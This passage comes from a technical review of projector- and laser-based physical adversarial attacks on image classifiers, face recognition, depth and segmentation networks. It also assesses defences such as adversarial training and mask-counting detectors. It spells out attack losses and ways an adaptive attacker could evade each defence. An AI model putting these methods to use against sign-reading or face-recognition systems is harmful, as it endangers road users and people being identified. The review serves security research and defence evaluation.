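In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang use GS-ProCams to compute a single pattern for many viewpoints and three classifiers: Inception v3, ViT and ConvNeXt v2. They photograph the scene from 18 positions under five projections each, for a total of 90 photographs, compared with SPAA's 503 for a single position. The projections are black, white, grey, a calibration pattern and a colour pattern that differs between positions. The black projection isolates the room light, and the calibration pattern gives the software features to match between photographs. More positions can make the matching fail, because the projected light distorts how the surfaces look.

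For an untargeted attack, the loss to minimise is CAPAA's sum with an average over the V viewpoints:

L = (1/V) Σᵥ Σₖ ωₖ · zₖ(Î(x, v))

VIPA uses expectation over transformation, varying the camera position. Earlier attacks stretched or rotated a flat image to imitate a new viewpoint. VIPA instead renders each view from a scene model, which determines how perspective, hidden surfaces and highlights change.

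A classifier may label the unattacked object differently from different angles, so VIPA uses that classifier's most frequent label across the grey-lit views as the true label.

The optimisation starts from plain grey and runs for 30 steps. At each step, the algorithm renders all 18 views and obtains 54 predictions from the three classifiers. In a targeted attack, it strengthens the pattern if any of the 54 predictions gives the target label too little confidence, or if the average visible change is below a threshold. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter, using a combination of the change in the projected image, the change in the camera images and ΔE.

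The published results suggest that the algorithm seldom reached the second kind of step. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 should produce stronger patterns, but the average ΔE in untargeted attacks rose only from 1.58 to 1.59. If one view keeps the confidence test from passing, or 30 steps are too few to reach the threshold, the algorithm uses every step to strengthen the attack. The patterns would then be faint mainly because the run is short.

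### Results at 20 new viewpoints

Han and colleagues projected the finished patterns onto five scenes and photographed each from 20 random positions not among the 18. For the envelope scene, these positions were 63 to 75 centimetres away and up to 57 degrees to the side. The table gives averages over the scenes, classifiers and three thresholds.

| Method | Patterns per scene | Untargeted success | Targeted success | ΔE, untargeted |
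|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | one per classifier | 58.33% | 7.22% | 1.58–1.94 |
| CAPAA | one for all three | 56.89% | 18.78% | 1.64 |
| VIPA, one classifier | one per classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% | 1.53–1.54 |
| VIPA | one for all three | 74.89% | 32.00% | 1.58–1.59 |

VIPA had the highest success rate in every scene for both kinds of attack. Its patterns were not always the faintest, although Han and colleagues claim better stealth throughout. At a threshold of 4, VIPA and SPAA had the same ΔE, and on the water jug VIPA's patterns were clearly more visible than SPAA's or CAPAA's.

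In this comparison, CAPAA no longer outperformed SPAA in untargeted attacks. Each SPAA pattern was now tested only on the classifier it was made for, which is consistent with transfer accounting for much of the earlier gap. But the classifiers, objects and viewpoints had also changed.

In its original tests, SPAA had a far higher targeted success rate, 61% to 90%. Possible reasons for the lower figure here include the moving camera, two newer classifiers and fainter patterns. Bingyao Huang is an author of SPAA, CAPAA, GS-ProCams and VIPA, so these comparisons also lack an independent check.

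VIPA's success varied between objects. Untargeted attacks worked in 63% of tests on a can of hair spray and 91% of tests on a jersey. Targeted attacks got the jersey classified as a sweatshirt in 56% of tests, but got a water jug classified as a coffeepot in only 18%. These targets resemble the real objects, but when Han and colleagues tried to get a teddy bear classified as sunscreen, every method failed.

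They varied the number of views in the optimisation to isolate the effect of averaging over viewpoints. They had already dismantled the original scenes, so they built three new ones.

| Views in the optimisation | Untargeted success | Targeted success | ΔE, untargeted, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% | 1.59 |
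| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% | 1.62 |

This is the best evidence in the study. Success rose by 40 percentage points and was still rising at 18 views, while visibility increased only slightly. With one view, the method did no better than SPAA did in the main experiment, so the Gaussian model seems to help mostly by making the averaging possible. Success also depends heavily on the scene. With the same 18 views, the same method scored 16 points lower on the original five scenes than in the last row.

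The untargeted rates may be somewhat inflated, because a classifier counts as fooled even if it already misreads the object under grey light from an unusual angle. Han and colleagues report no error rate for grey light at the 20 test positions.

The experiments also leave open whether VIPA's patterns transfer to unknown models, because the three test classifiers are the same three that supplied the gradients. Success on them shows only that one pattern can fool several known models. CAPAA's supplementary test remains the better evidence on transfer, though its results were modest.

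Patterns this faint require a very accurate scene model. VIPA changed the camera image by about 1% of the brightness range, judging by its signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels. The typical error of GS-ProCams was five times as large, though it was measured in different scenes and under strongly textured patterns. Errors that affect the grey-lit and attacked images equally do no harm, and a faint pattern probably produces smaller errors. Han and colleagues do not report how often the attack succeeded in simulation, so the drop in success rate from digital to physical tests is unknown.

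Once the pattern is ready, the camera can move freely, but the object has to stay still. Han and colleagues often had to restart the experiment after even a slight accidental shift. Fitting the scene model took about 15 minutes, and the attack took another 30 to 45 on a laptop.

### Correcting for cheap projectors and cameras

Nguyen and colleagues largely did not measure the effect of the equipment in their 2020 face recognition tests. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it with a portable projector and a phone. Such a projector shows fewer pixels than its input contains, so fine detail disappears. It also distorts colours, and its refresh rate interferes with the phone's shutter to produce moving bands.

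Jiang and colleagues accounted for these effects only approximately. They favoured patterns with little variation inside each small block, kept the values in the range where the projector responds predictably, and simulated the bands during optimisation. They found that greyscale patterns mostly lost less than coloured ones. A single pattern had to work on five photographs of the same face, taken from slightly different angles.

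Jiang and colleagues tested five artificial heads or masks and five real people, and measured the similarity score that the recognition network gave the lit face and the target's face. On average, this score was 14% lower after projection than in the digital test. The drop depended strongly on access to the model. In the published scores for grey patterns, the average drop was about 22% for the network used to compute the pattern and about 10% for the two others. A likely reason is that some of the pattern's extra effect on the first network came from detail that the projector could not reproduce. Even after projection, that network still gave higher scores on average than the others.

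The corrections contributed less than the headline suggests. On one plastic head, the score after projection was 0.69 without them, 0.71 with the resolution correction and 0.74 with the colour correction. The study used only one projector and one phone, so it shows that an attacker can adapt a pattern to known equipment, but not whether the pattern still works with other equipment.

In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to make projected patterns work across a range of cameras. They combined a model of how skin reflects projected and natural light with a neural network that simulates the software inside a camera. According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025), this network can vary six settings, including contrast, colour correction and noise removal. Optimising the pattern across these settings extends expectation over transformation to the camera's processing.

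Liu and colleagues report that the method worked in digital and physical tests, and that alignment errors were negligible in 50 physical trials. Their reflection model uses a curve measured for Asian skin. Other skin reflects a different share of each wavelength, so predictions for other people would need separate measurements.

### Optimising with the projector in the loop

*Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (December 2025) tests every candidate pattern in the real scene and uses no gradients. An evolution strategy draws about 30 patterns at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers project and photograph each one, run the depth network on the photographs, and shift the distribution towards the patterns that worked best.

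The target is the depth map the network produces when the attacked object is absent, and the search minimises the difference over the object's pixels:

f(x) = Σ |d_estimated − d_target|

A separate score measures how much of the object remains in the network's depth estimate, from 0 (vanished) to 1 (untouched). If a locker is 2 metres away, the wall behind it is 3 metres away, and the network estimates 2.7 metres for the locker, the score is (3 − 2.7)/(3 − 2) = 0.3.

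The tests used an indoor scene at one-twelfth scale. Against Depth Anything v2, a recent depth network, the remaining score was 0.312, and the locker's edges were still visible. The researchers also optimised a pattern in simulation for an older network. It made the right half of the locker vanish in simulation but had a much weaker effect in the real scene. The pattern they optimised with the projector running had roughly the same effect in the real scene as the other pattern had in simulation.

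That accuracy took many photographs. The search against Depth Anything ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 photographs, which would take about 15 hours at one per second. The number of patterns per round depends on how many values each pattern contains, and 32 implies roughly 11,300 to 15,800 values. Measuring a gradient by changing one value at a time would have used the same number of photographs in three to five steps. The resulting patterns are conspicuous because the search did not penalise visible changes.

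### Laser spots from gradient maps

Lasers can also project perturbations computed from a model's gradients. *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025) uses a map that scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's output to select a small number of pixels to change. The selection also accounts for the laser's narrow range of wavelengths, which mainly affects the camera's colour channels that respond to that range.

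A hologram then forms the spots by controlling how light waves reinforce and cancel one another. The researchers compute the hologram with the Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm, which alternates between correcting the hologram and correcting the image it would produce. A filter suppresses a ghost copy of the image that holograms tend to create.

The study's abstract reports targeted errors in real camera systems under varying conditions, but no success rates. This is evidence that the technique can work, but little indication of how reliable it is or how it compares with an ordinary projector. A few isolated spots would also work better against a classifier than against a segmentation network, where the attacker usually has to change the labels across a whole region.

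### What segmentation would require

To attack a segmentation network from many viewpoints, VIPA's loss would have to compare label maps. One form it could take is:

L = (1/V) Σᵥ (1/Nᵥ) Σᵢ wᵥᵢ · ℓ(pᵥᵢ, yᵥᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss at pixel i in view v, p is the network's prediction, y is the label, w is a weight like those in SegPGD and CosPGD, and Nᵥ is the number of pixels included in the loss for that view. Without division by Nᵥ, a close view in which the object covers 40,000 pixels would have four times the influence of a distant one in which it covers 10,000. At VIPA's resolution of 800 by 800 pixels, 18 full views contain 11.5 million labels, whereas a single classifier gives 18, one per view.

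The labels have to agree across views. VIPA's majority vote chooses one label for the whole scene, but segmentation needs a vote for every surface point. Suppose a point near the rim of a cup is visible in 16 of the 18 views, and the network labels it "cup" in 13 of them and "table" in three. The two views where the point is hidden don't count, and the vote labels it "cup" in all 16.

A Gaussian scene model already contains the geometry for this. Each disc could carry a class label, and the model could render the labels with the same weights it uses for colour. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.18, if the first two discs belong to the cup and the third to the table, the pixel is 0.80 cup and 0.18 table, so its label is "cup". *DefenseSplat* (2026) lists 3D semantic segmentation as an existing use of Gaussian scenes, so this part doesn't require a new technique.

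A targeted attack could follow the design of the depth attack, which also sums an error over an object's pixels and uses the scene without the object as its target. A segmentation attack that hides an object would need such a target for every viewpoint. If the network labels the empty background differently across viewpoints, the targets would call for conflicting changes to the same projected light.

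*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) alters digital images to attack a network that reconstructs a scene from several views at once. The changes have to be geometrically consistent between those views. A projector provides much of this consistency automatically because every camera records the same light on the same surface, though shiny surfaces are the main exception.

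Glass would be much harder because GS-ProCams treats the surfaces it lights as opaque, and its training pushes them towards full opacity. Light that passes through a window lands on whatever is behind it, and from another viewpoint the lit spot appears behind a different part of the glass. A polarised pattern would also require discs that describe how a material changes polarisation. The captured basis images avoid both problems, but only for one camera position. Covering 18 positions would take 306 photographs, 17 at each.

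A segmentation attack would also need a different rule for alternating between strength and stealthiness. VIPA strengthens a pattern until all 54 predictions are wrong with enough confidence. A segmentation attack would almost never meet that condition at every pixel, so it would need a threshold based on the share of pixels whose predicted class changes or on the IoU in each view.

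## What weakens these attacks, and which defences have been tested

### How much light reaches the target

Manufacturers state a projector's brightness in lumens, the total light it emits. The effect on a target depends on lux, or lumens per square metre:

E = Φ/A

Here Φ is the projector's output in lumens and A is the area it lights. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of 2,000 lumens spread over one square metre, which produces 2,000 lux of white light.

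| Surrounding light | Lux | Projector's 2,000 lux compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast day at sunrise or sunset | 40 | 50 times as bright |
| Clear day at sunrise or sunset | 400 | 5 times as bright |
| Office | 500 | 4 times as bright |
| Sunny day | 18,000 | one ninth as bright |

Much of the light usually misses the target. The projector in the SLAP experiments emitted about 2,200 lumens and put about 800 lux on the stop sign, so it lit about 2.75 square metres. An octagonal sign 60 centimetres across covers about 0.3 square metres, or 11% of that area.

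To outshine full sun as strongly as it outshone the light in the darkest test room, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign. That would take about 330,000 lumens if the same share of light missed the sign, and 36,000 lumens even if all of it hit.

Projected light gets dimmer with distance because it spreads over a larger area. For example, a 5,000-lumen projector that lights an area 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high from 6 metres away gives about 1,670 lux. From 12 metres, with the same lens setting, the area is 4 by 3 metres and the light falls to about 420 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated a range of 7.5 metres for a $3,200 projector and 13 metres for a $44,379 one.

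### Exposure, surfaces and movement

Automatic exposure weakens the pattern further in bright light. The webcam Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure colours exposed each frame for 33 milliseconds at 120 lux but only 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, so the sensor collected much less of the projector's light.

Car headlights also add light to a sign, but Lovisotto and colleagues found the effect negligible in the road test, though they expect high beams to weaken the attack. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues calculate that European rules limit ordinary headlights to about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away.

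Dark surfaces reflect little of the projected light. Suppose a white wall reflects 80% of the light that reaches it and a black tyre reflects 5%. Both are under 400 lux, and a projector adds 800 lux, which triples the light on each. If the camera records the wall at 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 1 with the projector off, the wall rises to 0.90. The tyre rises only from 0.019 to 0.056, an increase of about ten levels out of 255. Shiny surfaces reflect most of the light in one direction, so a camera elsewhere records little of the pattern, while a camera in that direction may record only a saturated highlight. Thin objects are also difficult targets, and Lovisotto and colleagues give a bicycle as an example.

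These limits narrow the range of possible images. OPAD's theoretical analysis describes this effect for a linear classifier. Brightness also limits polarised projection.

If the projector moves, the pattern can land in the wrong place. SLAP's grid had 25 cells across a 60-centimetre sign, so each cell was 2.4 centimetres wide. If a projector 13 metres away turns by a tenth of a degree, the pattern shifts by 2.3 centimetres, almost a full cell. Moving the camera changes the pattern's size in the image. When the sign is 90 pixels wide, each cell covers 3.6 pixels. When the sign is less than 25 pixels wide, neighbouring cells start to merge.

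*Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) describes an attack that works without a model's weights. It also identifies low light as the dangerous setting and leaves defences to future work.

### What an adaptive attacker would do

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the pattern to defeat both the model and the defence. If the defence gives each image a suspicion score D and raises an alarm above a threshold τ, the attacker can solve:

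minimise over x the average of L_adv(Î(x)) + μ · max(0, D(Î(x)) − τ)

L_adv falls as the attack succeeds, and μ sets the weight given to avoiding an alarm. With a threshold of 22 and μ = 0.1, a score of 30 adds a penalty of 0.1 × (30 − 22) = 0.8, while a score of 20 adds none because it is below the threshold.

If the defence retrains the model, the attacker computes gradients through the new weights. If it randomly changes the input, the attacker averages over those changes, a method called expectation over transformation. A score that moves in whole steps has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation or use a search that needs no gradients.

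Even when the attacker has full access to the model, an attack can fail because the projector may be unable to produce a pattern that fools the model without raising an alarm. A defence is strong when the projector cannot produce such a pattern.

### SLAP's tests of three defences

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences on the sign classifiers Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. They did not test defences for the object detectors, which researchers had explored less.

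SentiNet detects physical attacks such as printed patches. It finds the area that most influences the classifier and pastes it onto harmless images. If the classifier then mislabels many of them, the area probably contains an attack. This works for a small, powerful patch, but a projected pattern covers most of the sign, and the classifier also relies on most of the sign when there is no attack. SentiNet therefore missed the SLAP patterns in 93% to 100% of frames, depending on the classifier, the light level and the test settings, even though the patterns had not been adapted to evade it.

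Input randomisation randomly resizes and pads each image before classification. Lovisotto and colleagues did adversarial training with images attacked using FGSM. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the classifier missed the stop sign.

| Classifier and room light | No defence | Input randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN, 120 lux | 99.96 | 99.55 | 20.23 |
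| Gtsrb-CNN, 300 lux | 56.51 | 86.78 | 48.18 |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 600 lux | 12.79 | 51.37 | 10.91 |
| Lisa-CNN, 120 lux | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Lisa-CNN, 300 lux | 99.81 | 99.98 | 0.00 |
| Lisa-CNN, 600 lux | 69.05 | 95.71 | 0.04 |

Input randomisation did not help, and in brighter rooms the classifiers missed the sign more often with it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it made the classifiers less accurate in general, so some of these misses were not due to the attack. They had also optimised their patterns over random changes in size and position, which prepared the patterns for this kind of defence.

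Adversarial training worked much better, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by less than half a percentage point. It almost eliminated the attack on Lisa-CNN. For Gtsrb-CNN, it helped greatly at 120 lux but only slightly at 300 lux.

However, the attacker did not adapt to the retrained classifiers. Lovisotto and colleagues tested them on existing videos, which showed patterns computed for the original weights. The test therefore measured whether patterns made for the old network also fooled the new one, and such transfer can fail without any defence. For example, at 120 lux, patterns made for Lisa-CNN fooled the ordinary Gtsrb-CNN in only 6.8% of frames. A useful control would have been to retrain each classifier without attacked images and run it on the same videos.

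An attacker with full access to the retrained classifier could repeat the optimisation using its weights and the same colour model. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an adaptive defender but not an adaptive attacker. Researchers have tested robust segmentation networks against digital attacks computed on the networks' own weights, but not against projected patterns.

### Counting shapes under infrared light

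Zimmer and colleagues built a detector that uses the Segment Anything Model. Its F1-score of up to 99% comes from tests on an infrared attack, not on visible patterns from a projector.

In that attack, an infrared flashlight shines onto a traffic sign through a transparent film printed with squares. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a colour shift, mostly in red. The squares block the infrared and leave patches of normal colour. A random search moves some of the squares, checks the classifier's output and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The attack does not use the model's weights.

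The squares add edges and shapes that ordinary signs lack. The detector runs Segment Anything on the image, counts the masks it returns, and raises an alarm if there are too many. The table gives the results for photographs from a fixed camera and from a moving car.

| | Fixed camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Alarm threshold (masks) | 22 | 9 |
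| Clean images accepted | 100% | 96.6% |
| Attacks missed | 2.05% | 25.3% |
| F1-score | 99% | 85% |

The F1-score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of attacks the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On the moving-car set, precision is about 98% and recall about 75%, which gives an F1 score of 85%. But attacked images greatly outnumber clean ones in both sets, which inflates the score. A detector that raised an alarm for every image would score 94% on the fixed-camera set and 83% on the moving-car set. The low rate of false alarms is better evidence that the detector works.

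The two thresholds are a further weakness. Signs photographed from a car up to 30 metres away appear smaller and produce fewer masks, so a real system would need to adjust the threshold to the sign's size. Zimmer and colleagues also appear to have chosen each threshold using the same images they report results on.

Adversarial training and image smoothing, which were compared with the detector, left the attack successful in 62% to 68% of cases. Those figures come from digital tests and the 25.3% comes from photographs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

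Zimmer and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to keep the number of masks low. The random search needs no gradient, so the attacker could add the mask count to the score that the search minimises. An attacker with gradients could instead lower the scores that Segment Anything gives its candidate masks, as a smooth substitute for the count. Using fewer squares might also keep the count low. In a digital test at 2,000 lux, 16 squares still made Gtsrb-CNN misread 87% of signs, compared with 94% for 192 squares.

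The results also do not show how well the detector would work on projected patterns. A coarse grid of bright colours might produce many extra masks, but a faint or smooth pattern might produce none. Projector attacks often already include a smoothness penalty, which could reduce the number of visible shapes.

An infrared filter over the camera sensor would block the flashlight attack entirely but would not stop attacks that use visible light. Zimmer and colleagues object that the filter would add cost and impair vision at night.

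### Lighting-aware segmentation

Liu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*, added a module to Segment Anything to make it more reliable under changing light. The image encoder, which turns the image into features, keeps its original weights. The module adjusts those features with three gates:

x′ = x · G_channel · G_spatial · G_contrast

The channel gate weights types of feature, because a change in brightness or colour affects some types more than others. The spatial gate weights locations, to deal with shadows and highlights. The contrast gate detects edges. The three gate values are multiplied, so all of them must be high for a feature to remain strong. Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, leave about 7% of the feature's strength.

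The contrast gate uses a fixed Laplacian filter, which adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the centre. If all five values are 0.4, the result is zero. If one neighbour rises to 0.9, the result is 0.5. Adding 0.2 to every value changes neither result, so an even increase in brightness does not affect the output. But a projected pattern can create new edges, and the filter cannot distinguish them from the edges of real objects.

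For training, Liu and colleagues paired each image with a relit copy. They used nine digital operations, such as changes in exposure, colour temperature and shadow, and also rendered scenes under different lights. Because the objects do not move, both images have the same correct masks. The training loss is:

L = L_seg + 5 · |p_original − p_relit|

L_seg measures segmentation errors on the original image and its relit copy. The second term penalises differences between the model's predictions for them. If the model gives a pixel a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the relit copy, the difference is 0.3.

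The table gives the mean IoU for two versions of Segment Anything, before and after adding the module and retraining the part that produces the masks.

| Model and dataset | Original images, before | Original images, after | Relit images, before | Relit images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM, Cityscapes | 0.474 | 0.785 | 0.471 | 0.782 |
| HQ-SAM, COCO | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.654 | 0.815 |
| SAM 3, Cityscapes | 0.650 | 0.766 | 0.649 | 0.763 |
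| SAM 3, COCO | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.760 | 0.820 |

The gains are large but about the same on original and relit images, and relighting had barely affected the models to begin with. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better segmentation in general rather than from resistance to lighting changes.

Tests with stronger relighting give clearer evidence of robustness. At the most severe setting, the original Segment Anything lost 1.87% of its mean IoU on Cityscapes, and the adapted version lost 0.74%. On Pascal VOC, adaptation reduced the loss only from 1.80% to 1.69%. The adapted SAM 3 also scored higher on real night images, 0.743 compared with 0.662, without training on that dataset. But its gains in fog, rain and snow were at least as large.

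These tests use ordinary lighting changes, not patterns computed to damage the masks. Random relighting may never produce the arrangement of colours that causes the worst error. Gradients can pass through every part of the module, so an attacker with full access could include it in the optimisation without changing the method. The attacker would also need to average over different user prompts.

### Checks across views and over time

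A system with several cameras could compare the labels from each camera and raise an alarm when they disagree. An attacker can optimise for this too, because *VIPA* already averages its loss over 18 viewpoints. But an untargeted attack may produce a different wrong label in each view, which would still trigger the alarm. A targeted attack has to produce the same label in every view, and in the 18-view test about 51% of individual predictions showed the target label. If errors in two views were independent, both would show that label about 26% of the time. The errors are probably related, so the true figure could be higher. *VIPA*'s experiments did not include such an alarm.

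Temporal defences look for labels or boxes that change unexpectedly between frames. Zimmer and colleagues expect these defences to have little effect on their infrared attack, but they did not test one. In their best result, from a video of a passing car, the wrong label appeared in 162 of 163 frames. When the goal was to hide a sign at 10 kilometres per hour, the detector still found it in about a fifth of the frames, which might be enough for tracking software to notice.

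A check for sudden changes between frames would work best when brightness, distance or movement makes the projected pattern fail intermittently. An attacker could evade the check by adding a penalty for changes between simulated frames and switching the pattern on before the target comes into view.

Face recognition systems often include checks for photographs and masks held in front of the camera. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these checks, which are designed for static objects, would miss changing light patterns, but they left testing this to future work.

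### Checks with a second sensor

LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, could confirm that an object is present even when a projector hides it from a camera. Zhou and colleagues assumed a car that relies only on cameras, so they did not test their attack on the model car against LiDAR. LiDAR would help less with a traffic sign whose meaning depends on its printed symbols, because it mainly measures the sign's shape and position.

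A second sensor can also be attacked. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the frustum attack, which adds false LiDAR measurements that remain consistent with the camera image. The attack's developers tested it on five models that combine camera and LiDAR data. The attack requires control over the LiDAR signal, which an ordinary visible-light projector does not provide. An attacker with full access to both models could compute gradients through the whole system, but the projector would still have little influence on the LiDAR input.

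For glass segmentation, a system could compare the masks from a polarisation network and a colour-only network. A pattern that changes only polarisation has no gradient through the colour-only network, so the attacker could not fool both without adding visible colour. This defence is still only a proposal, and the two networks may also disagree about glass when there is no attack.
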